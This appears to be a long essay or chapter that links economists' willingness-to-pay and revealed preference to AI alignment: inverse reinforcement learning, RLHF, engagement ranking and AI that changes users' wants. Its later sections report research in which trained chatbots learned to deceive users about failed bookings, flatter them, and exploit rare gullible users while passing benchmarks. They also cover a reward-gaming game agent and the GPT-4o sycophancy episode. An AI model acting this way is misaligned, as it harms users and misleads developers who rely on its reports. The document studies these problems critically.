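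Deference to people's choices can also justify large changes. If the residents would pay 150 for clean water, the test favours stopping the factory's pollution even if the factory has the right to pollute. The students' willingness to pay for everyone to leave TikTok is an argument against the platform in the economists' own terms. Hutt's inheritance taxes would have caused considerable upheaval in Britain in 1936.

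Any alternative measure embeds values too. A referendum ignores how strongly people feel, and an official who relies on happiness surveys has to assume that happiness is what matters. Steven Kelman, an American critic of cost-benefit analysis, wanted governments to treat some things as presumptive rights. Regulation's *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) includes a reply about what should happen if cleaner air means that workers lose their jobs. If clean air and jobs are both rights, somebody has to weigh their moral importance, which is hard without knowing how many asthmatics would benefit and how many workers would lose. Critics therefore cannot demand a value-free measure, but they can still argue that some values are better than others.

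The hardest question for a critic is who may overrule other people's wants. Fellner and Spash write that society constructs wants, and that legislation could easily change them given the political will. But legislators grew up in the same society, so if being shaped by society discredits a shopper's wants, it discredits theirs too.

A critic can avoid the problem by overruling nobody and only declining to treat payments as proof that an economy serves people well. Wolcher's argument suggests a more ambitious response. He is interested in how people's preferences can change, sometimes completely, when they meet face to face. An economist who records bids one at a time will miss these changes. A government could let the residents and the factory's workers argue with each other before asking what either group wanted. Somebody would still need the authority to decide who took part and when the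 discussion ended, but that is a much smaller power than deciding which wants are false.

### Economists' politics and their findings

Some critics suspect the economists as well as the measure. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) investigated whether economists' politics show in their research. They matched members of the American Economic Association to records of campaign donations and petitions, which identified the politics of 2,471 economists whose papers they had. They then used a computer program to find which phrases went with which politics. For example, right-leaning economists used "rent seeking" and "stock return" more often in their papers, and left-leaning ones used "child care" and "minimum wage" more often. Given one author from each side, the program correctly identified which was further right about seven times in ten.

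The researchers then used the program to estimate the politics of many more economists, and compared the estimates with 237 published results on matters such as minimum wages, job training and how far taxes discourage work. Economists whom the program placed further right tended to report results that favoured less government intervention. To show the size of the difference, the researchers use a formula for the best top rate of income tax, 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5ε), where ε is how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax. Moving from the most left-leaning authors in that field to the most right-leaning raises ε by about 0.24, which lowers the rate from 77 to 60 per cent.

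Jelveh and colleagues do not claim that politics caused these differences. Economists might adopt their politics because of what they find, though the pattern remained when the program used only the first half of each author's papers. Among the 46 results from economists whose politics they had observed directly, the correlation was positive but not statistically significant, although Jelveh and colleagues state otherwise in one passage.

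The study does not test whether WTP favours the existing order. The closest results, on the value of recreational areas and alternative fuels, are in a comparison group of 262 that the researchers expected to have no political slant, and they found no correlation in that group. Comparing left with right also cannot detect an assumption that both sides share. If every economist assumed that the factory owned the river, their answers would favour pollution regardless of their politics.

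Shared assumptions can also favour change. The tax formula gives no weight to an extra dollar in the hands of the very rich, which is a value judgement against the existing distribution of income. Anyone who uses the formula accepts that judgement, whether their estimate of ε gives a tax rate of 77 per cent or 60.

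## Learning human values from observed behaviour

A travel app that booked the commuter's tickets would face much the same problem as the ministry. It could record that she takes the fast train at 9 euros when the slow one costs 5, but planning a journey she has never made would require information about what she wants. Engineers who build such systems infer people's wants from their behaviour, as economists do, and then train a machine to satisfy those wants.

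### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an engineer gives a machine a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The machine then finds by trial and error which actions produce the most reward. Writing a good reward function is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without finishing the course.

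In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, usually assuming that she acts optimally or nearly so. A machine that has inferred how she trades minutes against euros can plan journeys she has never made, whereas one trained only to copy her could not do better than she does or cope with an unfamiliar station.

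People don't always choose the same way twice, so engineers need a formula that allows for this. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common one makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × u), where u is the option's expected utility and β is how sharply the person chooses. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options, A and B, and β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula:

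P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)),

where rA and rB are the rewards of the two options.

Companies use this formula to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the formula fits the raters' choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the rated pairs without a separate reward model.

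The same formula can describe the commuter. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate of the value of travel time, that her utility falls by 0.3 for each extra euro and by 0.06 for each extra minute. At fares of 5 and 9 euros, the 20 minutes she saves on the fast train add 1.2 to her utility and the extra 4 euros subtract 1.2, so she would take each train half the time. If the fast train cost 7 euros, its utility would be 0.6 higher than the slow train's, and she would take it on about 65 per cent of mornings.

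### Strength without money

An ordinal ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Economists measure that strength by how much the person is willing to pay, while the Bradley-Terry formula estimates it from how often the person chooses one option over the other.

| How often she picks A | Implied gap in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |

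The formula infers the strength of a preference only from how inconsistently a person chooses. This is reasonable, since people waver more when they value the options about equally. But if someone picks A every time, the formula implies an infinite gap in value, whether she loves A or only slightly prefers it. Perfectly consistent choices therefore reveal only the order of her preferences, which is all economists had before they used money to measure value.

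Choice frequency is also a poor measure for comparing the strength of people's preferences. Suppose Anna and Ben both value short answers over long ones by 1 unit. Anna rates quickly, with a β of 1, and picks the short answer 73 per cent of the time. Ben reads more carefully, with a β of 2, and picks it 88 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumes a β of 1 for both will wrongly conclude that Ben cares twice as much.

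The error can reverse a decision. If Anna instead preferred long answers by a true gap of 1.5, she would pick them 82 per cent of the time. The engineer would record 1.5 for her and 2 for Ben, and would train the chatbot to be brief, although Anna's preference is stronger. Ratings measure only the gap multiplied by β, much as bids in the log-income example roughly measured a person's gain multiplied by income. The transport statistician avoids the problem by dividing the effect of a minute by the effect of a euro, which cancels β. But the result is willingness to pay, so differences in income distort the comparison instead.

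Developers pool ratings from many people, so 73 per cent may be the share of raters who preferred A. The implied gap is 1 even if those raters hardly care and the other 27 per cent care a great deal, as with the residents who outvoted the playground. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) add in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that pairwise ratings don't show why a rater preferred an answer. A rater also can't separate what she likes from what she thinks is good for the public, which is close to Sen's complaint about a single preference ordering.

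To find what such ratings miss, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 short written answers in which people in 75 countries described how they wanted an AI system to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. But some of those who asked for truth wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Some people wanted the system to seem human and others objected. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. The disagreements are still a good reason to doubt that one reward model could represent everybody.

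### One behaviour, opposite wants

So far the engineer has assumed that people's mistakes are random, but many are not. The students whose social security numbers affected their bids for keyboards, for example, erred in a predictable direction. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot learn from behaviour alone both what a person wants and where she goes wrong, however much data it has.

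They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her skill, reasoning and bias. Her behaviour is p(R). They also suppose that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation could add nothing. Even then, several quite different accounts of the commuter fit her behaviour.

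| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful machine would buy her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To arrive early (R) | She picks the best option | The fast ticket |
| Anti-rational | To arrive late (−R) | She picks the worst option | The slow ticket |
| Habit | Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | Either, since neither matters to her |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce her behaviour. A perfect score on the economists' tests of consistency would not show which account is right, because a person who reliably picked the worst option by her own standards would be just as consistent as one who picked the best.

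Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The anti-rational account needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as its opposite. The habit account needs only a description of the behaviour. A sensible friend might say that the commuter wants to reach the nursery on time, underestimates delays and buys coffee she later regrets. That account has to produce the same behaviour and also specify which parts are mistakes, so it is probably longer.

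Preferring simpler accounts would therefore tend to lead us to pick the habit over the sensible account, and would not help us tell the sensible account from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the habit and the minus signs for any programming language that is not contrived to make them false. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that even one person's view can differ from one occasion to another.

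Opposite wants can lie behind the same act in ordinary cases, not just in implausible ones like the anti-rational commuter. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her friends could probably find out which by watching her play on other evenings, but they would be relying on shared ideas about how people think, which they did not get from observing Alice.

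Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers have to build some "normative assumptions" into any machine that infers what people want from how they behave. They hope a few modest ones will be enough. Revealed preference theory already contains one, since an economist who infers a ranking from a choice assumes that the person chose what she preferred.

### A purchase after an advertisement

The anti-rational account of the commuter is easy to dismiss because it is clearly less plausible than the other. When advertising influences a choice, two accounts of it can both be plausible. Suppose the commuter would not have paid 600 euros for a new phone last year, but she has since seen the maker's advertisements every evening and now buys one.

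One explanation is that the advertisements gave her a new want, which is now part of her reward function, and she is satisfying it sensibly. The other is that her reward function is the same as it was last year, and the advertisements have interfered with how she chooses. A machine designed around the first explanation would help her buy next year's phone, while one designed around the second would try to talk her out of it. Both explanations fit everything she bought before and after the campaign, so no amount of sales data could show which is right.

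Stigler and Becker would say that only her beliefs about the phone have changed. An engineer could check this by asking her what she expects of the phone.

This is much of the radical dispute in formal terms. Hayek counts acquired tastes, such as his own for Trollope, as part of what a person wants. Marcuse counts many of them as damage to a person's ability to judge. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an influence overrides someone's wants if it leads her to act in ways that lower her reward under her own reward function. This definition separates an informative advertisement from a manipulative one only if we already know her reward function, which is what the two sides dispute.

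A liberal economist who takes the purchase as proof that she wanted the phone is therefore relying on an assumption the data cannot support, and so is a radical who takes it as proof that the company manipulated her. Even identifying her reward function perfectly would not show whether she would have been better off with different wants, which was Gintis's question.

### Chips and salad

Social media companies infer what huge numbers of users want from how they behave. They predict which posts a user will click on, share or linger over, and show her those first. They call this behaviour engagement and treat it as a sign that she wants to see the post.

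*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that inferring what users value from their behaviour can fail even when a company cares only about their happiness. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, although refilling the salad would have been a kindness if she had finished that instead.

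Their model divides a user into two selves. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, and enjoys each video until she has had enough. After each video, the chance that she still wants more is q. The impulsive self is quicker. After each video there is a chance p that it starts the next one before the thoughtful self can intervene, which makes p a measure of how moreish the videos are. If a video is worth v to the thoughtful self while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then on average

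videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the videos she wanted, and the second covers those she watched because she couldn't stop. Suppose a video is worth 3 to her and her time is worth 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
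| Hold her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

Two different changes each double the length of her visits. One doubles her benefit and the other halves it, but a company that measures only the length of visits cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, engagement rises steadily until her benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point she quits the app, and the company loses its most engaged user without warning.

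Moreish videos may also be better, so moreishness is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement can also mislead even when viewers have no impulsive self, as when a company replaces one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing.

The model shows how engagement and benefit could diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. Most people would probably agree about the chips, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no one could have inferred it from session lengths.

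### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predictions of whether the user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. For each of 806 American users, the researchers recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets, presented in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

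The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may reflect a user's own choice of angry accounts. The algorithm's selection was 0.47 standard deviations angrier than that choice would explain. It was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and it left people feeling worse about the other side.

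Overall, users said they liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So for political tweets, users' answers conflicted with their behaviour.

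Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, mostly because people had rejected tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed based on people's considered answers might therefore do more to confirm what they already believe.

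These effects are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Twenty tweets is also a small pool, and with thousands available, users might have picked civil tweets from their opponents. The study measured one moment, so it cannot show whether the ranking had any lasting effect on what people wanted to read.

### The case for watching what people do

Companies have reason to look at what people click on as well as what they say they want, because people can answer a survey without giving anything up. Someone can ask for more foreign news in her feed without losing any of the gossip. If she then skips the foreign news every day for a year, her answer may describe the person she would like to be. Her clicks, like a payment, show what she chose when she had to give something up.

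Behaviour also provides more data than surveys do, by orders of magnitude according to Kleinberg and colleagues, who recommend using surveys mainly to find out where engagement can be trusted. Behavioural data is also more specific. The respondents who asked AI systems for truthfulness meant several different things by it, and a record of which answers each person accepted or sent back might show what that person meant.

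An engineer who relies on what people say rather than what they do still has to decide which statements count. A user may say in a survey that she wants less politics, tell a friend that she enjoys the arguments, and tell herself that she will delete the app. Treating one of these as her real view also requires a normative assumption.

### A forecast about what AI will serve

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AI systems to serve mostly whatever consumers spend their money on. This is more a forecast than an ideal. It resembles the descriptive use of consumer sovereignty and needs much less support than the normative use.

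Barnett's claim could be right as a forecast even if the radicals are right about everything else. A company that sells AI services needs to know what people will pay for, whether they want it because of reflection or advertising. If Barnett is right, AI systems will also do more for people who have more to spend. The forecast is least secure where the user is not the customer. Advertisers pay for most social media feeds, so a feed can give them what they pay for and still disappoint its readers.

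### Preferentism

Whether AI *should* serve people's preferences is a separate question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for the view that it should, and divide the view into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
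3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their preferences added together.

The first thesis corresponds to the first two steps of the argument about the train, from choice to ranking and from ranking to strength of preference. The third and fourth correspond to the steps from preference to benefit and from one person to society. Only the second is new, because it concerns how to design an agent, and a ministry does not have to design the commuter.

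In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such views are by reading 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. By their count, 79 per cent never defined or described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. They blame the field's reliance on economics, and object that economic theory treats capitalism as natural, though people have lived without market economies for most of human history.

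The reviewed papers will tend to use preferences because of how they were chosen. The reviewers searched for work that cited four well-known papers, at least three of which introduced or developed training on human ratings. The reviewers agreed with each other around 85 per cent of the time on preferences and utility, and 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53 per cent treated values as fixed means very little. The objection about capitalism is weaker than the counts, because a socialist planning office could also maximise a utility function, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not require a market.

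Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make more fundamental objections of their own. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If the commuter prefers the fast train because she promised her son to be on time, a machine that has learned only her ranking can't determine whether the fast train still matters when he is away with his grandmother. People may also be unable to rank some options. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a secure country without political freedom may find neither choice better, without thinking them equal. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number. Expected utility theory also covers only how to pursue preferences, not which preferences are acceptable.

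They also point out that a chatbot's raters are mostly judging something narrower than what they want from life, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. A reward model trained on such judgements may be a good guide to answering requests but a bad one to what would benefit the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the ratings record the raters' preferences at one moment, so a chatbot trained on them does not adjust as its users and the world change.

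As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone affected would negotiate and agree on. A travel assistant, for example, might have to be honest about delays, refuse hidden commissions from railway companies, and ask the commuter what she wants when her past choices conflict. These rules would apply even if breaking them were profitable, and even if she readily clicked on whatever the assistant showed her. Different systems would have different rules, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one reward function.

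An advantage of the proposal is that people who disagree about how to live often agree on how a travel agent or a doctor should behave. But unequal wealth and legal rights will affect what the parties to a negotiation settle for, as they did for the residents and the factory on the river. A radical economist could add that people's ideas of good service come from the same economy as their other wants. Roles would not make preferences unnecessary either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can be reasonable for limited tasks like shopping for groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh one thing against another. Even an honest travel assistant would need to know whether the commuter would rather have twenty minutes or 4 euros, and her past tickets would be some of the best evidence.

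## When the system changes the wants it learns from

A travel assistant that learns from the commuter's past tickets also affects which tickets she buys next, because it chooses which trains to show her. If engineers train it to satisfy her preferences, it can raise its score by finding better journeys or by getting her to want whatever journeys are easiest to supply. Training by trial and error strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, so the assistant can learn to change her wants without anyone at the company intending it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how hard it is to infer even a fixed reward function from behaviour. Her reward function changes while the assistant is learning it, partly because of what the assistant does.

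### Tastes that depend on the machine

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. In the usual model behind reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's action influences both her next θ and the next state of the world.

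Write r(a, θ) for the value that a person in state θ places on the machine's action a, leaving out the rest of the world for simplicity. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at time t and θ_T at the end. An engineer who wants one total score has to decide whose judgement to use at each step:

- her initial tastes: the sum of r(aₜ, θ₀);
- her tastes at each moment: the sum of r(aₜ, θₜ);
- her final tastes: the sum of r(aₜ, θ_T).

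The three sums are equal if her tastes never change, but they can favour opposite actions if her tastes do change. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every set of tastes the person could come to have.

### A month of prompts

Suppose a woman values an evening's reading at 10 and an evening on a video feed at 6. Left alone, she reads. An app then sends her prompts every evening for a month, and she watches the feed instead. By the end, she values the feed at 15 and reading at 3.

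Each evening on the feed is a loss of 4 by her initial tastes, because the feed is worth 6 to her and reading is worth 10. It is a gain of 12 by her final tastes, because the feed is worth 15 and reading is worth 3. Both sums are correct, but 7 of the 12 points come from the prompts having reduced her pleasure in reading.

If we judge her satisfaction moment by moment, she loses 4 an evening during the month, while she would still rather be reading. After that she gains 5 an evening, because the feed brings her 15 and reading used to bring her 10. This calculation compares her satisfaction at different times. The economists whom Galbraith criticised refused to make such comparisons.

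Suppose a machine has to decide whether to send the prompts, and considers only the first 60 evenings. To keep the sums simple, assume the prompts change her tastes all at once after the thirtieth evening. Without the prompts her tastes do not change, so her final tastes are the same as her initial ones.

| Tastes used to judge | Total without prompts | Total with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 600 | 360 |
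| At each moment | 600 | 630 |
| Final | 600 | 900 |

A machine that used her initial tastes would never send the prompts, and one that used her final tastes would always send them. If the machine scored each evening by her tastes at the time, the answer would depend on how many evenings it counted. With the prompts, she loses 120 points over the first 30 evenings and needs another 24 evenings to make up the loss, so the machine would send the prompts only if it counted more than 54 evenings.

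Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person whose tastes can change once and cannot change back. If her long-run average satisfaction could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a machine that maximises her moment-by-moment satisfaction over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. An economist who interviewed her afterwards would find her satisfied and see no sign of a loss, as happened with the keen driver and the overpriced park.

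### Why her first tastes are not a safe choice

A machine that serves the woman's initial tastes can keep her from changing them, even though many readers will feel that those tastes give the right answer about the feed. Suppose she already valued the feed at 15 and reading at 3 when the machine first measured her tastes. It would keep showing her videos, and if she began to drift back towards books, it would have an incentive to send prompts to stop her. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the machine every few months may not help, because by then she may say again that she prefers the feed.

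Serving a person's initial tastes can also change those tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would make him unhappy. His AI assistant could encourage him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. An assistant that judged everything by his first ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him there, whatever he said.

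The opposite case is learning, which the numbers from the reading example can also describe. In this version, the woman values an evening of television at 10 and an evening of piano practice at 6. A teaching app reminds her to practise, and after a month she values the piano at 15 and television at 3. The reminders harmed her by the standard of her initial tastes, though most people would call them a success. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story can make the influence look welcome without changing the mathematics. The right standard may therefore depend on facts that the model leaves out. Here those facts might be whether she asked for the reminders, whether they were truthful, and who profited from her practising.

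Carroll and colleagues compare five other standards, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Standard | What the machine does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural course | Judges each evening by the tastes she would have had without the machine | It cannot help her to improve on those tastes |
| No influence | Satisfies her moment by moment, but only in ways that leave her tastes on their natural course | It cannot give lessons or therapy that would change her |
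| One step | Considers only the next evening | It may use a misleading headline that wins a click tonight and loses her trust later |
| Chosen tastes | Judges everything by one set of tastes that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Unanimity | Acts only if every set of tastes she could come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing | It may never be able to act |

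A machine following any of these standards would send neither the prompts nor the piano reminders unless somebody picked the later tastes as the correct ones. Unanimity still allows some help. If the machine recommended a novel worth 11 by her first tastes and 4 by her later ones, in place of an option worth 10 and 3, both sets of tastes would approve. But it could not recommend anything that either set ranked below being left alone.

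Several of these standards also require someone to say what would happen if the machine did nothing. That is fairly clear for an app that sends prompts, but much less clear for a feed, which has to show its videos in some order.

### What current methods reward

Carroll and colleagues match their standards, with some simplification, to methods that companies already use. An engineer who trains a feed to collect the most clicks over time uses the user's tastes at each moment, since each click records what the user wants at that point. An engineer who learns a user's tastes once and then trains a chatbot on long simulated conversations uses the user's initial tastes.

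Human ratings of chatbot answers come closest to final tastes. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so she may already believe it. If a confidently stated mistake convinces her, she will rate it as highly as a correct answer. A developer who trains on her ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for persuading her as well as for being right.

Changing how far ahead a machine counts results will not reliably remove the problem. A machine that counts only one evening's results gains nothing from cultivating a taste that would improve its results next month, but it also ignores any harm that appears next month. YouTube explored training for longer-term results partly because short-term measures had favoured misleading headlines.

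### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn if developers trained it directly on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings, until the ratings stopped improving.

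They used four situations:

- Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
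- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree with them, however extreme they were.

Only the undecided users come close to the case of the woman with the feed. The users in the first situation already wanted the drugs, and the ticket buyers had been misled about a fact. Even the undecided users may have acted on false beliefs about smoking without acquiring a new taste for it. So the experiment is better evidence that training on approval produces flattery and deception than that it changes what people want.

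Averages can hide the damage. The researchers also tested a version of the first situation in which only 2 per cent of the users were gullible and the rest gave sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the gullible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before the training.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training did little, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better, but not in every case. The booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but talked more customers out of booking, which is harder to detect.

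All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice. They admit that the set-up for the undecided users was unrealistic. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit users who reward answers that harm them, even when such users are rare. It cannot show how often real users reward such answers.

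### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Some of this soon happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

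OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

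Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the checks the company used to approve a release tested for flattery. It went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

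People in the trial used both versions and favoured the new one, which a liberal economist might see as a fair test of what customers wanted. But they were judging individual answers within days of first seeing them. Someone may enjoy hearing that her plan is brilliant and still not want an adviser who says so about every plan. The episode gives no evidence that the update changed anyone's lasting tastes in the few days it was available. OpenAI's account also does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and nobody outside the company could verify it. The account does show that a company with several other checks in place released a worse product because its users approved of it.

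### Preferring the answer that flatters

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what such answers do to people who ask for advice. They first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had said yes. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

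The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether the flattery mattered. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial ones do, and half got one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger when people only imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, at 43 to 62 per cent and 21 to 28 per cent respectively. In one of the two experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but this made no significant difference to either outcome.

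People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. A developer who trained on those ratings would make the chatbot more flattering. Users rated the answers after the conversation had made them surer of themselves, so they may have liked the answers partly because they now believed them.

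It is a little less certain that the flattery served them worse. The researchers asked people about their intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out whether anyone's relationships suffered. In the discussions of real quarrels, no forum had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel that they owed nobody an apology. The researchers also compared the flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, so the comparison does not show how people would have felt if they had talked to nobody. But a chatbot that takes users' side in half of the cases where a whole forum thinks they are wrong is a poor source of advice, even if it is right about some quarrels.

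### Persuasion and payment

Flattery mostly tells people what they already want to hear, but language models can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The researchers then recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held at least about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

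In another experiment, the canvassers and the AI tried to persuade people to give real money to charity, and the AI did bring in donations. A donation is a payment, so this result bears directly on willingness to pay. Suppose a conversation raises the amount someone will give from £2 to £6. An economist who measures that person's willingness to pay afterwards will report a value three times as high as one who measures it before, though the charity does the same work with each pound.

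Which figure is better evidence depends on how the AI persuaded her. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their conversation partners on seven methods that might lead them to give, including explaining what a donation would achieve, stirring their emotions, and getting them to build on earlier commitments. Her later figure is better informed if she gave more because she learned that 6 pounds would pay for a vaccine, but her earlier one may be closer to what she wants if she gave more because refusing had become embarrassing. The canvassers all came from one firm, and typed conversation may have suited the AI better than it suited canvassers who had learned their work by talking.

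Donations are an imperfect guide to shopping, because someone who gives to charity may never find out what her money achieved, whereas someone who buys a bad pair of shoes soon knows and can refuse the next recommendation. Shapiro and colleagues found that most television advertising for familiar brands barely affected sales, so a persuasive chatbot may not do much better with soft drinks. Unlike a television advertisement, though, a chatbot can ask a buyer why she hesitates and respond to her reasons.

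The risk from advertising in a chatbot would depend on what the advertiser buys. A user can discount a labelled advertisement beside an answer, and the answer itself may be unaffected. If payment changes the answer, she gets a sales pitch from something she consulted for advice. If the company also trains the chatbot on completed purchases, the training will reward any persuasion that works, including persuading people to want things they will regret. Researchers could test for this by randomly varying whether the seller's payment affects the advice, recording what people buy, and asking them a month later whether they would buy it again.

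### Making the formation of wants part of the design

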